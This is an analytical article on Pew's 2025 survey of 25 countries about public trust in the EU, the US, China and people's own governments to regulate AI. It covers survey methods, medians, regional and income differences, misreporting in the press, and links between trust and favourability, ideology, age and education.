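# Trust in the EU, the US and China to regulate AI: Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries

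## The survey and the question it asked

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States, China and their own country to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China.

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi published these figures in *How People Around the World View AI* on 15 October 2025. At Pew, Jacob Poushter is an associate director in Global Attitudes research, Moira Fagan is a research associate and Manolo Corichi is a research analyst. Poushter's duties include designing questionnaires and developing topics for the annual Global Attitudes Survey (Pew Research Center, *Jacob Poushter*). The AI questions were a small part of the survey's spring 2025 round, which also covered people's general opinion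 of the EU, the US and China. Pew takes no positions on policy. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder.

### The interviews

Outside the US, 28,333 adults in 24 countries took part between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Interviewers spoke to people by phone in 13 of these countries and face to face in ten. In Australia, 99% of participants answered online, as members of a standing panel, and the rest by phone. The phone interviewers dialled random numbers, trying each up to five times. For the face-to-face interviews, Pew's contractors sampled areas, chose households within them and, in most countries, used a computer to pick which adult to interview.

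Most countries contributed about 1,000 people. Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) lists larger samples for South Africa (1,570), Australia (1,829) and India (3,545), and margins of error from 2.5 percentage points in Australia to 4.7 in Kenya. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most about 98/√*n* points, which would be 3.0 for Kenya's 1,049 interviews. Kenya's margin is larger partly because the interviewers worked in 105 villages and neighbourhoods, and neighbours tend to think alike, so another interview in the same place adds less information than one elsewhere. Weighting the answers to match the population also reduces precision. Pew estimates the combined "design effect" at 2.44, which makes the sample equivalent to about 430 independent interviews, and 98/√430 is 4.7. So if 58% of the Kenyans in the sample trust the EU, the share among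 all Kenyan adults could easily be 54% or 62%, and differences of two or three points between countries mean very little.

Interviewers stayed out of three Nigerian states for security reasons. They also did not cover several small Indian states and territories, East Jerusalem, and parts of Turkey hit by the 2023 earthquake. The survey's biggest gap is China, which is not one of the 25 countries. Americans rated the US, and people in nine member states rated the EU, but only people in other countries rated China.

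In the US, Pew surveyed members of its American Trends Panel, a standing group recruited by random sampling of home addresses. From 24 to 30 March, 3,605 members answered the trust question. A separate sample of 5,023 members answered the questions about awareness of AI, and about excitement or concern over it, from 9 to 15 June. Because Pew did not have both sets of answers from the same Americans, it could not check whether those who are excited about AI are also more trusting. Poushter and colleagues therefore leave the US out of some comparisons but include it in the medians.

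Interviewers worked face to face in all nine middle-income countries (as classified by the World Bank, by national income per person), but in only one high-income country, Israel. People may be politer to a visitor than on a web form, or less willing to admit that they have no view. This difference in method could account for part of any gap between richer and poorer countries, but the survey cannot measure how much.

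### Four ratings, not a choice

Pew asked people how much they trusted each of several "countries and organizations" to regulate the use of AI effectively. They were asked about the US, China, the EU and their own country. For each, they could answer "a lot of trust", "some", "not too much" or "no trust at all", or say that they were not sure. Pew counts the first two answers as trust and the next two as distrust. People who were not sure or refused to answer are in neither group.

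Combining the answers "a lot" and "some" into one figure hides how lukewarm much of the trust is. In all 25 countries, more people had some trust in the EU than had a lot. In Sweden, for instance, 45% had some and 9% had a lot.

Respondents rated each body separately, so they could trust all of them or none. The overlap is clearest in Nigeria, where 79% trusted the US, 79% trusted China and 72% trusted the EU. Those shares sum to 230%. If nobody had trusted all three, they could have summed to at most 200%, so at least 30% of Nigerians must have trusted all three. A gap of 53% to 37% between the EU and the US therefore doesn't mean that people chose the EU over the US by that margin. The gap also misses some preferences. Someone with a lot of trust in the EU and some trust in the US rates the EU higher, but counts once for each, just like someone who trusts both equally.

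The median is the middle figure in a ranking, so it can stay the same when other figures change. If 20%, 30%, 50%, 55% and 90% of people in five countries trust some power, the median is 50%. If the 90% fell to 60%, the median would still be 50%, but the average would drop from 49% to 43%. With 25 countries, the median is the thirteenth figure, which is South Korea's for trust in the EU and India's for trust in China. Pew ranks the countries separately for each answer, so the medians may not add up to 100%. For the EU, the medians for trust, distrust and "not sure" add up to 102%.

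The 53% for trust in the EU is the median of the 25 national results, so Greece counts as much as India. It is not the share of people who trust the EU across those countries or worldwide, and ten of the 25 countries are in Europe. China was not surveyed, but adding a country where nearly everyone trusted China would have raised the median for trust in China only from 27% to 29%.

### What the three powers had in place

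Pew's question did not describe the EU's, the US's or China's AI laws and policies to respondents. The EU had the broadest law, but little of it applied yet. The AI Act had been in force since 1 August 2024, according to a later amendment (Council of the European Union, 2026). A definition of an AI system, provisions on AI literacy and a very limited number of bans began to apply on 2 February 2025 (European Commission, *First rules of the Artificial Intelligence Act are now applicable*, 2025). Two days later, the Commission announced guidelines on prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Under the original timetable, most of the Act was to wait until 2 August 2026 (*Article 113*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). In the US, President Donald Trump revoked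 Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI on 20 January 2025 (*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for it, a deadline that fell after the last interview. China's rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures, audio or video, had applied to services for the public there since 15 August 2023 (Digital Policy Alert, *Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). On 14 March 2025, in the middle of fieldwork, Chinese regulators added rules on labelling AI-generated content, to take effect that September (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, 2025).

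In early 2025, China arguably had more AI rules in operation than the EU, yet median trust was higher for the EU. Either respondents were judging something other than rules in operation, or they disliked China's rules, and the trust question alone does not show which. Interview dates also differed by country. Interviews in Indonesia ran from 8 January to 23 February, starting before Trump took office and before the first EU bans applied, while those in Italy ran until 26 April.

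### Ratings from people who had heard little about AI

Many respondents are unlikely to have known about any of these rules, because they knew little or nothing about AI. In Kenya 49% of adults had heard or read nothing about it, and 12% had heard a lot. In India 35% had heard nothing, 14% had heard a lot, and 19% gave no answer. Kenya and India were the only countries where fewer than half of adults had heard at least a little.

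Most adults in Kenya and India rated the regulators, though fewer than half reported having heard even a little about AI. In Kenya, 77% expressed either trust or distrust in the EU to regulate AI and 48% had heard at least a little about it, so at least 29% gave a rating without reporting any awareness of AI. In India, about 93% rated their own country's ability to regulate AI and 46% had heard at least a little about it, so at least 47% gave a rating without reporting any awareness. India also had the highest trust in its own country of all 25, at 89%. Some 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust, so at least a quarter of the country's adults gave that answer without reporting that they had heard of AI.

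The awareness question opened with a one-sentence definition of AI as something designed to learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. That gave respondents little basis for rating their trust in a government to regulate AI, so their ratings must have come mostly from elsewhere, presumably from what they thought of the government in question. Even in Germany, probably few people could describe the AI Act. The ratings still reflect real attitudes, but they carry very little information about AI policy.

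Respondents without a view could also say that they were not sure, and how many did so varied enormously:

| Country | Heard a lot about AI | Heard nothing | Not sure about the EU | Not sure about the US | Not sure about China | Not sure about own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 11% | 37% | 27% | 20% | 21% |
| Argentina | 24% | 28% | 34% | 24% | 24% | 23% |
| Kenya | 12% | 49% | 22% | 19% | 19% | 18% |
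| India | 14% | 35% | 17% | 11% | 14% | 3% |
| Germany | 51% | 4% | 8% | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| Greece | 34% | 17% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Japan had the largest share of people who had heard a lot about AI and also the largest share who were unsure about the EU, so "not sure" was not most common where people knew least about AI. Distance may be part of the reason, since the Japanese were much less often unsure about China or Japan itself. Habits of answering surveys probably also differ between countries. In India, 14% refused to rate the EU, in addition to those who were unsure, so 31% gave no rating, close to the share in Argentina.

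All this makes a low trust figure hard to interpret by itself. The same share of people in Japan and the US, 43%, trusted the EU to regulate AI, but 40% of Americans distrusted it, compared with 21% of Japanese. Americans were divided, while Japanese people with a view leaned towards trust by two to one, and many others had no view. Age comparisons have the same problem. Poushter and colleagues note that in several countries people aged 50 and over were more often unsure about China than those under 35, so lower trust among older people need not mean that their distrust is higher by the same amount.

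### What "regulate effectively" leaves open

Even well-informed respondents had to interpret the question. Some will have taken effective regulation to mean strict regulation, and considered which power would ban the most dangerous uses. Others may think strict rules are bad, and trust the US because it has few of them. Respondents could also have taken the question to be about competence, and considered whether officials understand the technology and whether companies obey them.

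The word "effectively" is especially ambiguous when applied to China. A person can believe that the Chinese government is able to make AI companies obey, and also fear that it will use this power for its own ends and against everyone else's. This person could reasonably answer "a lot of trust" if they take "effectively" to be about control, or "no trust at all" if they take it to be about whose interests the control serves. The wording also leaves unclear where the regulation would apply. A Kenyan rating the EU might be thinking of European rules for Europeans, or of the EU overseeing AI everywhere, including in Kenya.

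Translation may have made the word's meaning even less clear, since interviewers outside the US worked in 37 languages. Poushter and colleagues caution that question wording can introduce error or bias into a poll, in addition to the margin of error. Their other two AI questions, on awareness and on excitement or concern, don't help distinguish these readings.

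## How trust compares across the 25 countries

A median of 53% of adults across the 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 34% distrusted it. More people distrusted the US (48%) than trusted it (37%), and the gap was wider for China (60% and 27%). The medians for people's own countries were 55% trust and 32% distrust, almost the same as for the EU.

Poushter and colleagues also published the share of people in each country who gave each answer. Their report doesn't include medians for the strongest answers, so those given here, like the other sums below, are calculated from the country figures. The median share with "a lot" of trust was 12% for the EU, 10% for the US and 8% for China. The median share with "no trust at all" was 12% for the EU, 19% for the US and 34% for China. So few people have a lot of trust in any of the three, and the EU leads because more people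 trust it somewhat and fewer don't trust it at all.

The medians also hide very large differences between countries:

| Country | Income group | Own country | EU | US | China | Most trusted of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% | US |
| Canada | High | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% | EU |
| Germany | High | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% | EU |
| Netherlands | High | 68% | 68% | 35% | 25% | EU |
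| Spain | High | 55% | 61% | 34% | 31% | EU |
| Hungary | High | 56% | 56% | 56% | 43% | EU and US tied |
| Sweden | High | 55% | 54% | 25% | 15% | EU |
| France | High | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% | EU |
| Poland | High | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% | EU |
| Italy | High | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% | EU |
| Greece | High | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% | EU |
| United Kingdom | High | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% | EU |
| Australia | High | 65% | 59% | 30% | 15% | EU |
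| Japan | High | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% | EU |
| South Korea | High | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% | US |
| India | Middle | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% | US |
| Indonesia | Middle | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% | China |
| Israel | High | 72% | 54% | 70% | 22% | US |
| Turkey | Middle | 60% | 36% | 23% | 32% | EU |
| Kenya | Middle | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% | US |
| Nigeria | Middle | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% | US and China tied |
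| South Africa | Middle | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% | China |
| Argentina | Middle | 33% | 31% | 35% | 39% | China |
| Brazil | Middle | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% | US |
| Mexico | Middle | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% | China |
| **Median** | | **55%** | **53%** | **37%** | **27%** | |

### Which power leads in each country

The EU was the most trusted of the three powers in 13 countries, the US in six (including the US itself) and China in four. In the other two, Hungary and Nigeria, there was a tie for first place.

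The one-point leads in Greece, Kenya and the US are too small to mean anything. The margin of error for a gap between two ratings by the same people is roughly 196 × √(*d*/*n*) points, where *d* is the share who trust one power but not the other and *n* is the equivalent number of interviews in a simple random sample. Pew Research Center gives a margin of 3.6 points for a single percentage from its 1,024 Canadian interviews, which makes *n* about 750. If we guess that *d* is 30%, the margin for a gap is about four points, so the leads in Japan (two points), Brazil and Mexico (three), and Turkey and Argentina (four) are also in doubt. Excluding these eight countries and the two ties, the EU leads in ten countries, the US in three (India, Israel and South Korea) and China in two (Indonesia and South Africa).

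The count also favours the EU because nine of the 25 countries are members. The EU led in eight of those nine and tied in Hungary. Among the 15 countries outside the EU and the US, the EU and the US each led in five, China led in four, and Nigeria was tied.

Yet the medians for the same 15 countries are 53% for the EU, 41% for the US and 32% for China. Both results hold because the EU often had majority trust without ranking first. Most people trusted it in Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria and South Korea, but in each of these countries more people trusted another power. The EU has majority trust in more countries than the US does, but outside its own members it does not rank first more often than the US.

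Poushter and colleagues report that median trust in the EU is 54% in its member countries and 48% elsewhere. They count the US among the 16 non-members. The 48% falls between the two middle figures, 44% in India and 53% in South Korea, and none of the 16 countries was near it. Leaving out just the US raises the median to 53%. The six-point difference is therefore weak evidence that people trust the EU more because they live in it.

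### Differences within and between regions

Trust in the EU to regulate AI varied widely among its members, from 71% in Germany and 68% in the Netherlands down to 42% in Italy and 38% in Greece, where 58% distrusted it. Opinion was evenly split in France, Poland and Italy, three of the EU's largest members. In the UK, which has left the EU, 56% trusted it, more than in France, Poland, Italy or Greece.

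In most of Europe, between a fifth and two fifths of people trusted the US. Hungary was the exception, at 56%, and it also had Europe's highest trust in China, at 43%. Between 58% and 60% of Greeks distrusted each of the three powers, and 73% distrusted their own country, which looks more like a general suspicion of governments than a view about AI rules.

People in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had little trust in any of the three powers. The highest share was the 39% of Argentines who trusted China. Only 26% of Brazilians trusted the EU, its lowest share in any of the 25 countries. Many people in the region were unsure, so low trust did not always mean that a majority felt distrust. In Argentina, 35% distrusted the EU and 34% were not sure about it. Mexicans had more definite views of the US, which 60% of them distrusted. In Canada, 56% distrusted the US.

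In Nigeria and Kenya, a majority trusted each of the EU, the US and China to regulate AI. Trust was unusually strong in Nigeria, where 47% had a lot of trust in the US and 44% in China. Kenyans mostly had "some" trust, and their figures for the three were within four points of each other. The gaps were wider in South Africa, where 57% trusted China, 50% the US and 42% the EU.

The widest range within any region was in Asia, where trust in China to regulate AI was 7% in Japan, 21% in South Korea, 27% in India and 64% in Indonesia. The share of Japanese with a lot of trust in China rounded to zero. Most Indonesians also trusted the EU and the US. In Australia, 51% had no trust in China at all, the highest such share in the survey. In the Middle East, opinion divided sharply over the US, which 70% of Israelis but only 23% of Turks trusted.

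### High-income and middle-income countries

Grouping the countries by income changes the order of the three powers:

| Median trust | EU | US | China | Own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 high-income countries | 54% | 36% | about 22% | 55% |
| 9 middle-income countries | 42% | 50% | 39% | 54% |

As a group, the nine middle-income countries trusted the US most, and trust in China was only three points lower than trust in the EU. The EU led in only one of the nine, Turkey, by a narrow margin. China came last in only one middle-income country, India, but in every high-income country except Italy, where it was one point ahead of the US.

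The middle-income group's figures depend heavily on which countries are included, though. Its 50% median for the US is South Africa's result, and the next country down is at 35%, so dropping one high-trust country such as Kenya would cut the median to about 43%. Trust also varies widely within the group. In Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Turkey, none of the three powers was trusted by more than 39% of people, while in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, at least one was trusted by 57% or more. Face-to-face interviews may have raised trust in general in these countries, but that would not easily explain why only the US and China gained.

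It seems safe to conclude that the EU's large lead is typical of high-income countries, but the evidence that income causes it is much weaker. Most of the high-income countries surveyed are in Europe or are American allies, and the nine middle-income countries are a small and varied group.

### Trust in one's own country

The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. More people trusted than distrusted their own country in 20 of the 25 countries. The exceptions were Argentina, Brazil, Greece, Italy and the US. In the US, the difference was three points.

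In 16 of the 25 countries, people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively at least as much as any other body they rated. In Greece, Kenya and Nigeria, their own country came last, behind the EU, the US and China. The gap was largest in Nigeria, where 46% trusted their own country and at least 72% trusted each of the other three.

In France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden, the share of people who trusted the EU to regulate AI was within one percentage point of the share who trusted their own country to do so. People may see the EU as part of their own system of government, or they may have given the same answer to similar questions. The shares could also be close because about as many people trusted only the EU as trusted only their own country. The gap was wider in Greece, where 16 points more people trusted the EU than trusted Greece, and in Poland, where trust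 in the EU was nine points lower than trust in Poland.

Results on this question depend heavily on how pollsters ask it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University, includes a survey by the polling company Ipsos from the same spring. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The two surveys agree on Spain, with 55% in both, and nearly agree on Indonesia, with 76% in Ipsos's survey and 74% in Pew's. In several other countries they are far apart:

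| Country | Pew: own country, "effectively" | Ipsos: government, "responsibly" |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |

Someone who dislikes the current government can still trust their country's courts and civil service, which would explain why most of Ipsos's figures here are lower. It does not explain Argentina, where trust was 28 points higher in the Ipsos survey. Differences in samples and answer options may account for some of that gap. These discrepancies are a reason to doubt any ranking of countries by how much their people trust them to regulate AI. They matter less for comparing trust in the EU, the US and China within a country, because the same people answered the same question about all three.

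### How much the result depends on using medians

The EU's median of 53% is South Korea's figure, and the next result down is France's 47%. Adding two countries with low trust in the EU would therefore lower the median to 47%, whereas adding two with high trust would raise it only to 54%. The simple average of the 25 national figures is 50% for the EU, 42% for the US and 31% for China, so the EU leads the US by eight points on the average and 16 on the median.

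The order of the three depends less on which countries Pew surveyed than the size of the gaps does. If Pew had also surveyed seven countries that answered exactly as South Africa did, with 42% trusting the EU and 50% the US, the EU's median would still have been a point higher than that of the US. Eight such countries would have put the US ahead.

Weighting countries by population reverses the order at once. With UN population estimates for mid-2023, the averages across the 25 countries are:

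| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 countries | 47% | 52% | 33% |
| Without India | 49% | 44% | 36% |

India alone causes the reversal. It has about 40% of the population of the 25 countries, and trust in the US was 20 points higher there than trust in the EU. These weights include children, but counting only adults would be unlikely to change the order, because India's weight would have to fall by about two thirds, to 490 million people, for the EU to draw level. Among Indians who gave a rating, 79% trusted the US and 64% trusted the EU, so missing opinions of the EU don't fully explain the US lead there.

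In a typical country among the 25, more people trust the EU than the US to regulate AI. Across the countries' combined population, more people probably trust the US, but that result depends very heavily on one survey of 3,545 people in India. The country-by-country result is a better guide to how an EU-led approach might be received in many separate countries.

Neither the medians nor the population-weighted averages represent the whole world, because the 25 countries hold only about 44% of its population. China was not surveyed. Including it would barely have changed median trust in China, but if 90% of people there trusted their own government to regulate AI, the weighted average would have risen from 33% to 49%.

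### How others retold the result

The loose wording began with Pew, where Poushter and colleagues wrote that "more people globally tend to trust the EU" than the US or China, and gave the medians in the next sentence. Taken literally, that claim means a greater number of people trust the EU, which the weighted figures contradict in the comparison with the US.

News outlets often left out that Pew's figures were medians across countries. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* reported that "48% of people" had little or no trust in the US to regulate AI, and that "60% of people" had little or none in China. Weighted by population, the shares across the 25 countries are only about 32% and 50%. Axios also said that Pew interviewed people by phone in 25 countries outside the US, but Pew surveyed 24 and interviewed people in person in ten of them.

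In *AI anxiety*, an article for The National, Combs likewise began by saying that "more people" trusted the EU, though he quoted the median for China further down. Pew had named Indonesia and South Africa as examples of places where people were more likely to trust China than the US. Combs added Kenya and Nigeria, but trust in China and the US was level in Nigeria, and the US was a point ahead in Kenya.

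The AI Index came out on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026), and a second round of coverage followed. Stanford HAI repeated the three medians correctly while claiming that the EU is more trusted "globally". AI News kept the word "median", and The Decoder kept "globally" but left out the figures. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* gave the EU's 53% as a median but described the other two medians, 37% and 27%, as percentages "of respondents".

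Stanford HAI also wrote incorrectly in its AI Index that China "consistently received the lowest ratings across countries". China ranked last of the three powers in 16 countries, the EU in five (Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and the US in four (Indonesia, Italy, Mexico and Turkey). In eight of the nine middle-income countries, people trusted China at least as much as they trusted one of the other two.

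## Who trusts which power, and the link to its general image

People who like a power are far more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to do so, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, 57% of people who viewed the US favourably trusted it, compared with 12% of those who viewed it unfavourably. Trust in China among Turks was 55% for those with a favourable view of the country and 21% for those with an unfavourable one.

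Poushter and colleagues found such a gap for China in all 25 countries, for the US in the 24 countries other than the US, and for the EU in nearly all 25. They gave percentages only for the three examples above, which they may have picked because they are striking, so gaps elsewhere could be smaller.

### Favourable views in 2025

In the same interviews, Pew asked people whether their overall opinion of each power was very favourable, somewhat favourable, somewhat unfavourable or very unfavourable. A median of 62% had a favourable view of the EU, according to Pew Research Center's *Opinions of the EU remain mostly favorable across 25 countries*. The median for the US, excluding Americans' views of their own country, was 49% (Pew's *Views of the United States*). For China it was 36% (Silver, Clancy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of China and Xi Jinping*).

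These medians are in the same order as those for trust to regulate AI (53%, 37% and 27%), with similar gaps. The EU led the US by 13 points on favourability and by 16 on AI.

Pew also published national results for each power. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) from June has those for the US, and documents with the same title from July and September have those for China and the EU. Here are some of them beside the shares who trusted each power on AI:

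| Country | EU: favourable | EU: trust | US: favourable | US: trust | China: favourable | China: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 71% | 71% | 33% | 33% | 29% | 23% |
| Poland | 60% | 44% | 55% | 37% | 35% | 13% |
| Greece | 39% | 38% | 45% | 37% | 56% | 34% |
| Turkey | 42% | 36% | 25% | 23% | 35% | 32% |
| Indonesia | 62% | 58% | 48% | 54% | 65% | 64% |
| South Korea | 73% | 53% | 61% | 58% | 19% | 21% |
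| Nigeria | 73% | 72% | 78% | 79% | 81% | 79% |
| South Africa | 47% | 42% | 50% | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Brazil | 52% | 26% | 56% | 35% | 51% | 32% |
| Mexico | 54% | 35% | 29% | 24% | 56% | 38% |

In South Africa, 57% trusted China to regulate AI and 50% trusted the US, and the same shares had a favorable opinion of each country. Indonesians also had a better opinion of China than of the US and trusted it more on AI. Pew Research Center's *Views of the U.S. have worsened while opinions of China have improved* (2025) reports that people liked China more than the US in seven countries. These include Indonesia, South Africa, Mexico, Turkey and Kenya, and the national results show that the other two are Greece and Spain.

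In four of the seven countries (Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey), people also trusted China more than the US on AI, but in Greece, Kenya and Spain they did not. Greeks were 11 points more likely to have a favourable view of China than of the US, yet they trusted the two about equally on AI, so they were not simply repeating their general opinion.

Silver and colleagues also found that views of China tend to be more positive in countries with lower GDP per person. Middle-income countries' greater trust in China to regulate AI is therefore probably not specific to AI.

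The survey measured trust in the US after the country's image had worsened. Favourable views of the US had fallen since 2024 in 15 of the 24 countries and risen only in Israel, Nigeria and Turkey. They dropped from 61% to 29% in Mexico, from 47% to 19% in Sweden, from 77% to 55% in Poland and from 54% to 34% in Canada. According to Pew Research Center's *U.S. Image Declines in Many Nations Amid Low Confidence in Trump*, most interviews took place after Trump met Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on 28 February 2025 and before he announced worldwide tariffs on 2 April. Over the same year, favourable views of China rose in 15 of 25 countries and fell only in South Korea.

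If a country's general image affects trust in it to regulate AI, the US would probably have scored better in early 2024. Poushter and colleagues give no earlier AI figures that would settle this. Their survey also predates the further falls in the US image that Pew Research Center (2026) found.

### What the gaps add up to

The share of a country's people who trust a power, *T*, depends on three numbers: the share with a favourable view, *F*, the rate of trust among those people, *a*, and the rate among everyone else, *b*:

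*T* = *F* × *a* + (1 − *F*) × *b*

Rearranging gives *F* = (*T* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). For the US in Turkey, that is (23 − 12) / (57 − 12), or 24%, compared with Pew's published figure of 25%. For the EU in Poland, the formula gives 61%, and Pew found 60%.

For China in Turkey, the formula gives a favourable share of 32%, while Pew found 35%. The fit is worse because the formula treats the 9% of Turks who gave no opinion of China as if they had an unfavourable one. Trust among people with a favourable view (35% × 55%) and an unfavourable view (56% × 21%) adds up to 31% of the population, so about one point of the 32% national trust figure must come from those with no opinion. These checks show that the published figures are consistent, but not that liking a power causes people to trust it.

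Suppose, though, that it does, and that both rates of trust stay fixed while a power's image improves. A ten-point rise in favourability would then raise trust by 10% of the gap between the rates, which is 4.5 points for the US in Turkey, 4.4 for the EU in Poland and 3.4 for China in Turkey. Even if everyone in Turkey came to like the US, trust in it on AI would rise only to 57%. The real effect could well be smaller, because people who have only just come to like a country are probably less enthusiastic than those who have liked it for years.

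Favourability alone cannot explain the differences between countries. Germans were 11 points more likely than Poles to view the EU favourably, which at the Polish rates would add about five points of trust, but the actual gap in trust was 27 points. Even if everyone who liked the EU trusted it and nobody else did, favourability would explain only 11 of those points. Most of the gap must therefore be between Germans and Poles who have the same opinion of the EU. 73% of both South Koreans and Nigerians viewed the EU favourably, but 53% of South Koreans and 72% of Nigerians trusted it on AI.

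### Left and right, party, age and education

Trust in the US divides mainly along political lines. In 15 of the 22 countries where Pew asked about ideology, people on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the US to regulate AI. Australia had the widest gap, with 15% on the left and 53% on the right. In Spain, the figures were 21% and 45%. Turkey was the only country where the pattern was reversed, with 30% of the left and 16% of the right trusting the US. It was also the only country where people on the left were more likely than those on the right to think that American democracy works well (49% and 28%).

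Americans were similarly divided about their own country, with 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusting the US to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and those who lean Democratic. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their own country to regulate AI.

For the EU, the left–right gap is reversed in some countries, with people on the left trusting it more. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted it, compared with 61% on the right. Poushter and colleagues also list nine right-wing populist parties whose supporters were less likely than other people in their country to trust the EU on AI. Pew counted a party as populist if at least two of three sources based on expert judgement did so, and counted people as supporters if they had a favourable opinion of the party. The EU was trusted by 43% of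 Alternative for Germany (AfD) supporters and 78% of other Germans, with smaller gaps for the Sweden Democrats (39% and 60%) and Law and Justice in Poland (32% and 51%). The gap was smallest for the Dutch Party for Freedom, 60% of whose supporters trusted the EU.

Supporters of most of these parties were also more likely than other people to trust the US, so they aren't suspicious of every government or institution.

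The same groups are divided in their general opinions, usually by more:

| Groups compared | Favourable view | Trust on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Australians on the US: right and left | 60% and 12% | 53% and 15% |
| Israelis on the US: right and left | 97% and 55% | 77% and 64% |
| Germans on the EU: AfD opponents and supporters | 82% and 28% | 78% and 43% |

More AfD supporters trusted the EU on AI (43%) than had a favourable view of it (28%), so at least 15% of them must have trusted it on AI without viewing it favourably. Pew didn't ask why, but they may think of AI rules as a technical matter that Brussels can handle, whatever else they dislike about it, or they may want someone to restrain American technology companies.

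In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. The gap was largest in Spain, where 54% of the younger group and 21% of the older group trusted it. In Britain, the figures were 33% and 16%. Older people's "not sure" answers explain part of the gap in several countries, but younger people also had a better general opinion of China in most of them. In Britain, Canada and Poland, the age gap in favourable views of China was 27 or 28 points, wider than the gap in trust on AI. Younger adults were also more likely to trust the US in ten countries, including Nigeria (82% and 65%).

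Ideology matters much less for views of China. Silver and colleagues found that the two were not closely related in most countries, and Poushter and colleagues report no left–right pattern in trust in China to regulate AI.

Education mattered more for trust in the EU than for trust in the US or China. In 19 countries, people with more education were more likely to trust the EU to regulate AI. In Britain, 67% of those who had studied beyond secondary school trusted it, compared with 49% of everyone else.

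### Image, general trust or regulatory record

All this fits the idea that people's general opinion of a power influences whether they trust it to regulate AI, which psychologists call a halo effect. This effect would be natural among the many respondents who had heard little about AI.

But a power's general image can't explain every answer. In India, 41% gave no overall opinion of the EU, while only 31% gave no rating of it on AI, so at least 10% rated it on AI without having given an overall opinion. In Brazil, 52% had a favourable view of the EU, yet 48% distrusted it on AI.

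Some people may instead be readier to trust any institution. Those who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust the US to regulate it in 19 countries, China in 15 and their own country in 19, and they generally trusted the EU more too. In Greece, 62% of mainly excited people trusted the EU and 51% trusted Greece itself, compared with 30% and 16% of mainly concerned people. Only 10% of Greeks were mainly excited, or roughly 100 people in a typical sample of 1,000, so the margin of error for them is at least ten points. Trust could also affect how people feel about AI, as those who expect governments to control it have less reason to worry.

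A general readiness to trust could create a favourability gap even if opinions of the power itself had no effect, because a trusting respondent would say both that they like China and that they trust it. Comparing two powers within each country should largely remove this effect, since a habit of trusting everyone, or of being polite to an interviewer, should raise the scores of both.

Countries that view China more favourably relative to the US also tend to trust it more, relative to the US, to regulate AI. Across the 24 countries outside the US, the correlation between China's lead over the US in favourable views and its lead in trust on AI (negative where the US is ahead) is 0.94, calculated from the national figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the countries lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. India, Israel, Japan and South Korea, where the US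 is far ahead on both measures, account for some of this, but without them the correlation is still 0.81. The equivalent correlation for the EU's leads over the US is 0.90 across all 24 countries.

So general trust is a good explanation for why Nigerians rated all three powers highly and Greeks rated none of them highly, but a poor one for which power came first. Each power's general image explains the ranking much better. These correlations use national averages, which can hide what individuals think, but the gaps between people in Poland and Turkey show the same pattern.

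The national figures show no sign that the EU gained trust from its record of regulating AI. The EU had a broad AI law, while the US had just revoked its main order on AI safety, so people who wanted strict rules and judged each power on its record should have trusted the EU more than its general image would suggest. A straight line fitted to the 24 countries implies that where people like the EU and the US equally, trust in the EU on AI is about one point lower than trust in the US, with a margin of error of three or four points. The same calculation for China and the US puts trust in China about five points lower, with a margin of two or three. China's gap could reflect a specific worry about how it would use control over AI, or respect for American expertise in the technology.

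The political divides are also hard to explain by the record alone. In Australia, 15% of people on the left and 53% of those on the right trusted the US to regulate AI, though both groups were rating the same American policies. They may have judged those policies by different standards, with some preferring lighter rules. But Australians were even more divided in their general opinion of the US, which makes it more likely that most were reacting to the country or its president.

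The education gap is the best evidence that the EU's record on regulating AI affects trust, because people with more education had generally heard more about AI and may have known that the EU had passed a law. But they may also just like the EU more. A better test would compare people who had heard a lot about AI with people who had heard nothing. If the record matters, the favourability gap should be narrower among those who had heard a lot. Poushter and colleagues did not publish trust in the three powers by awareness of AI.

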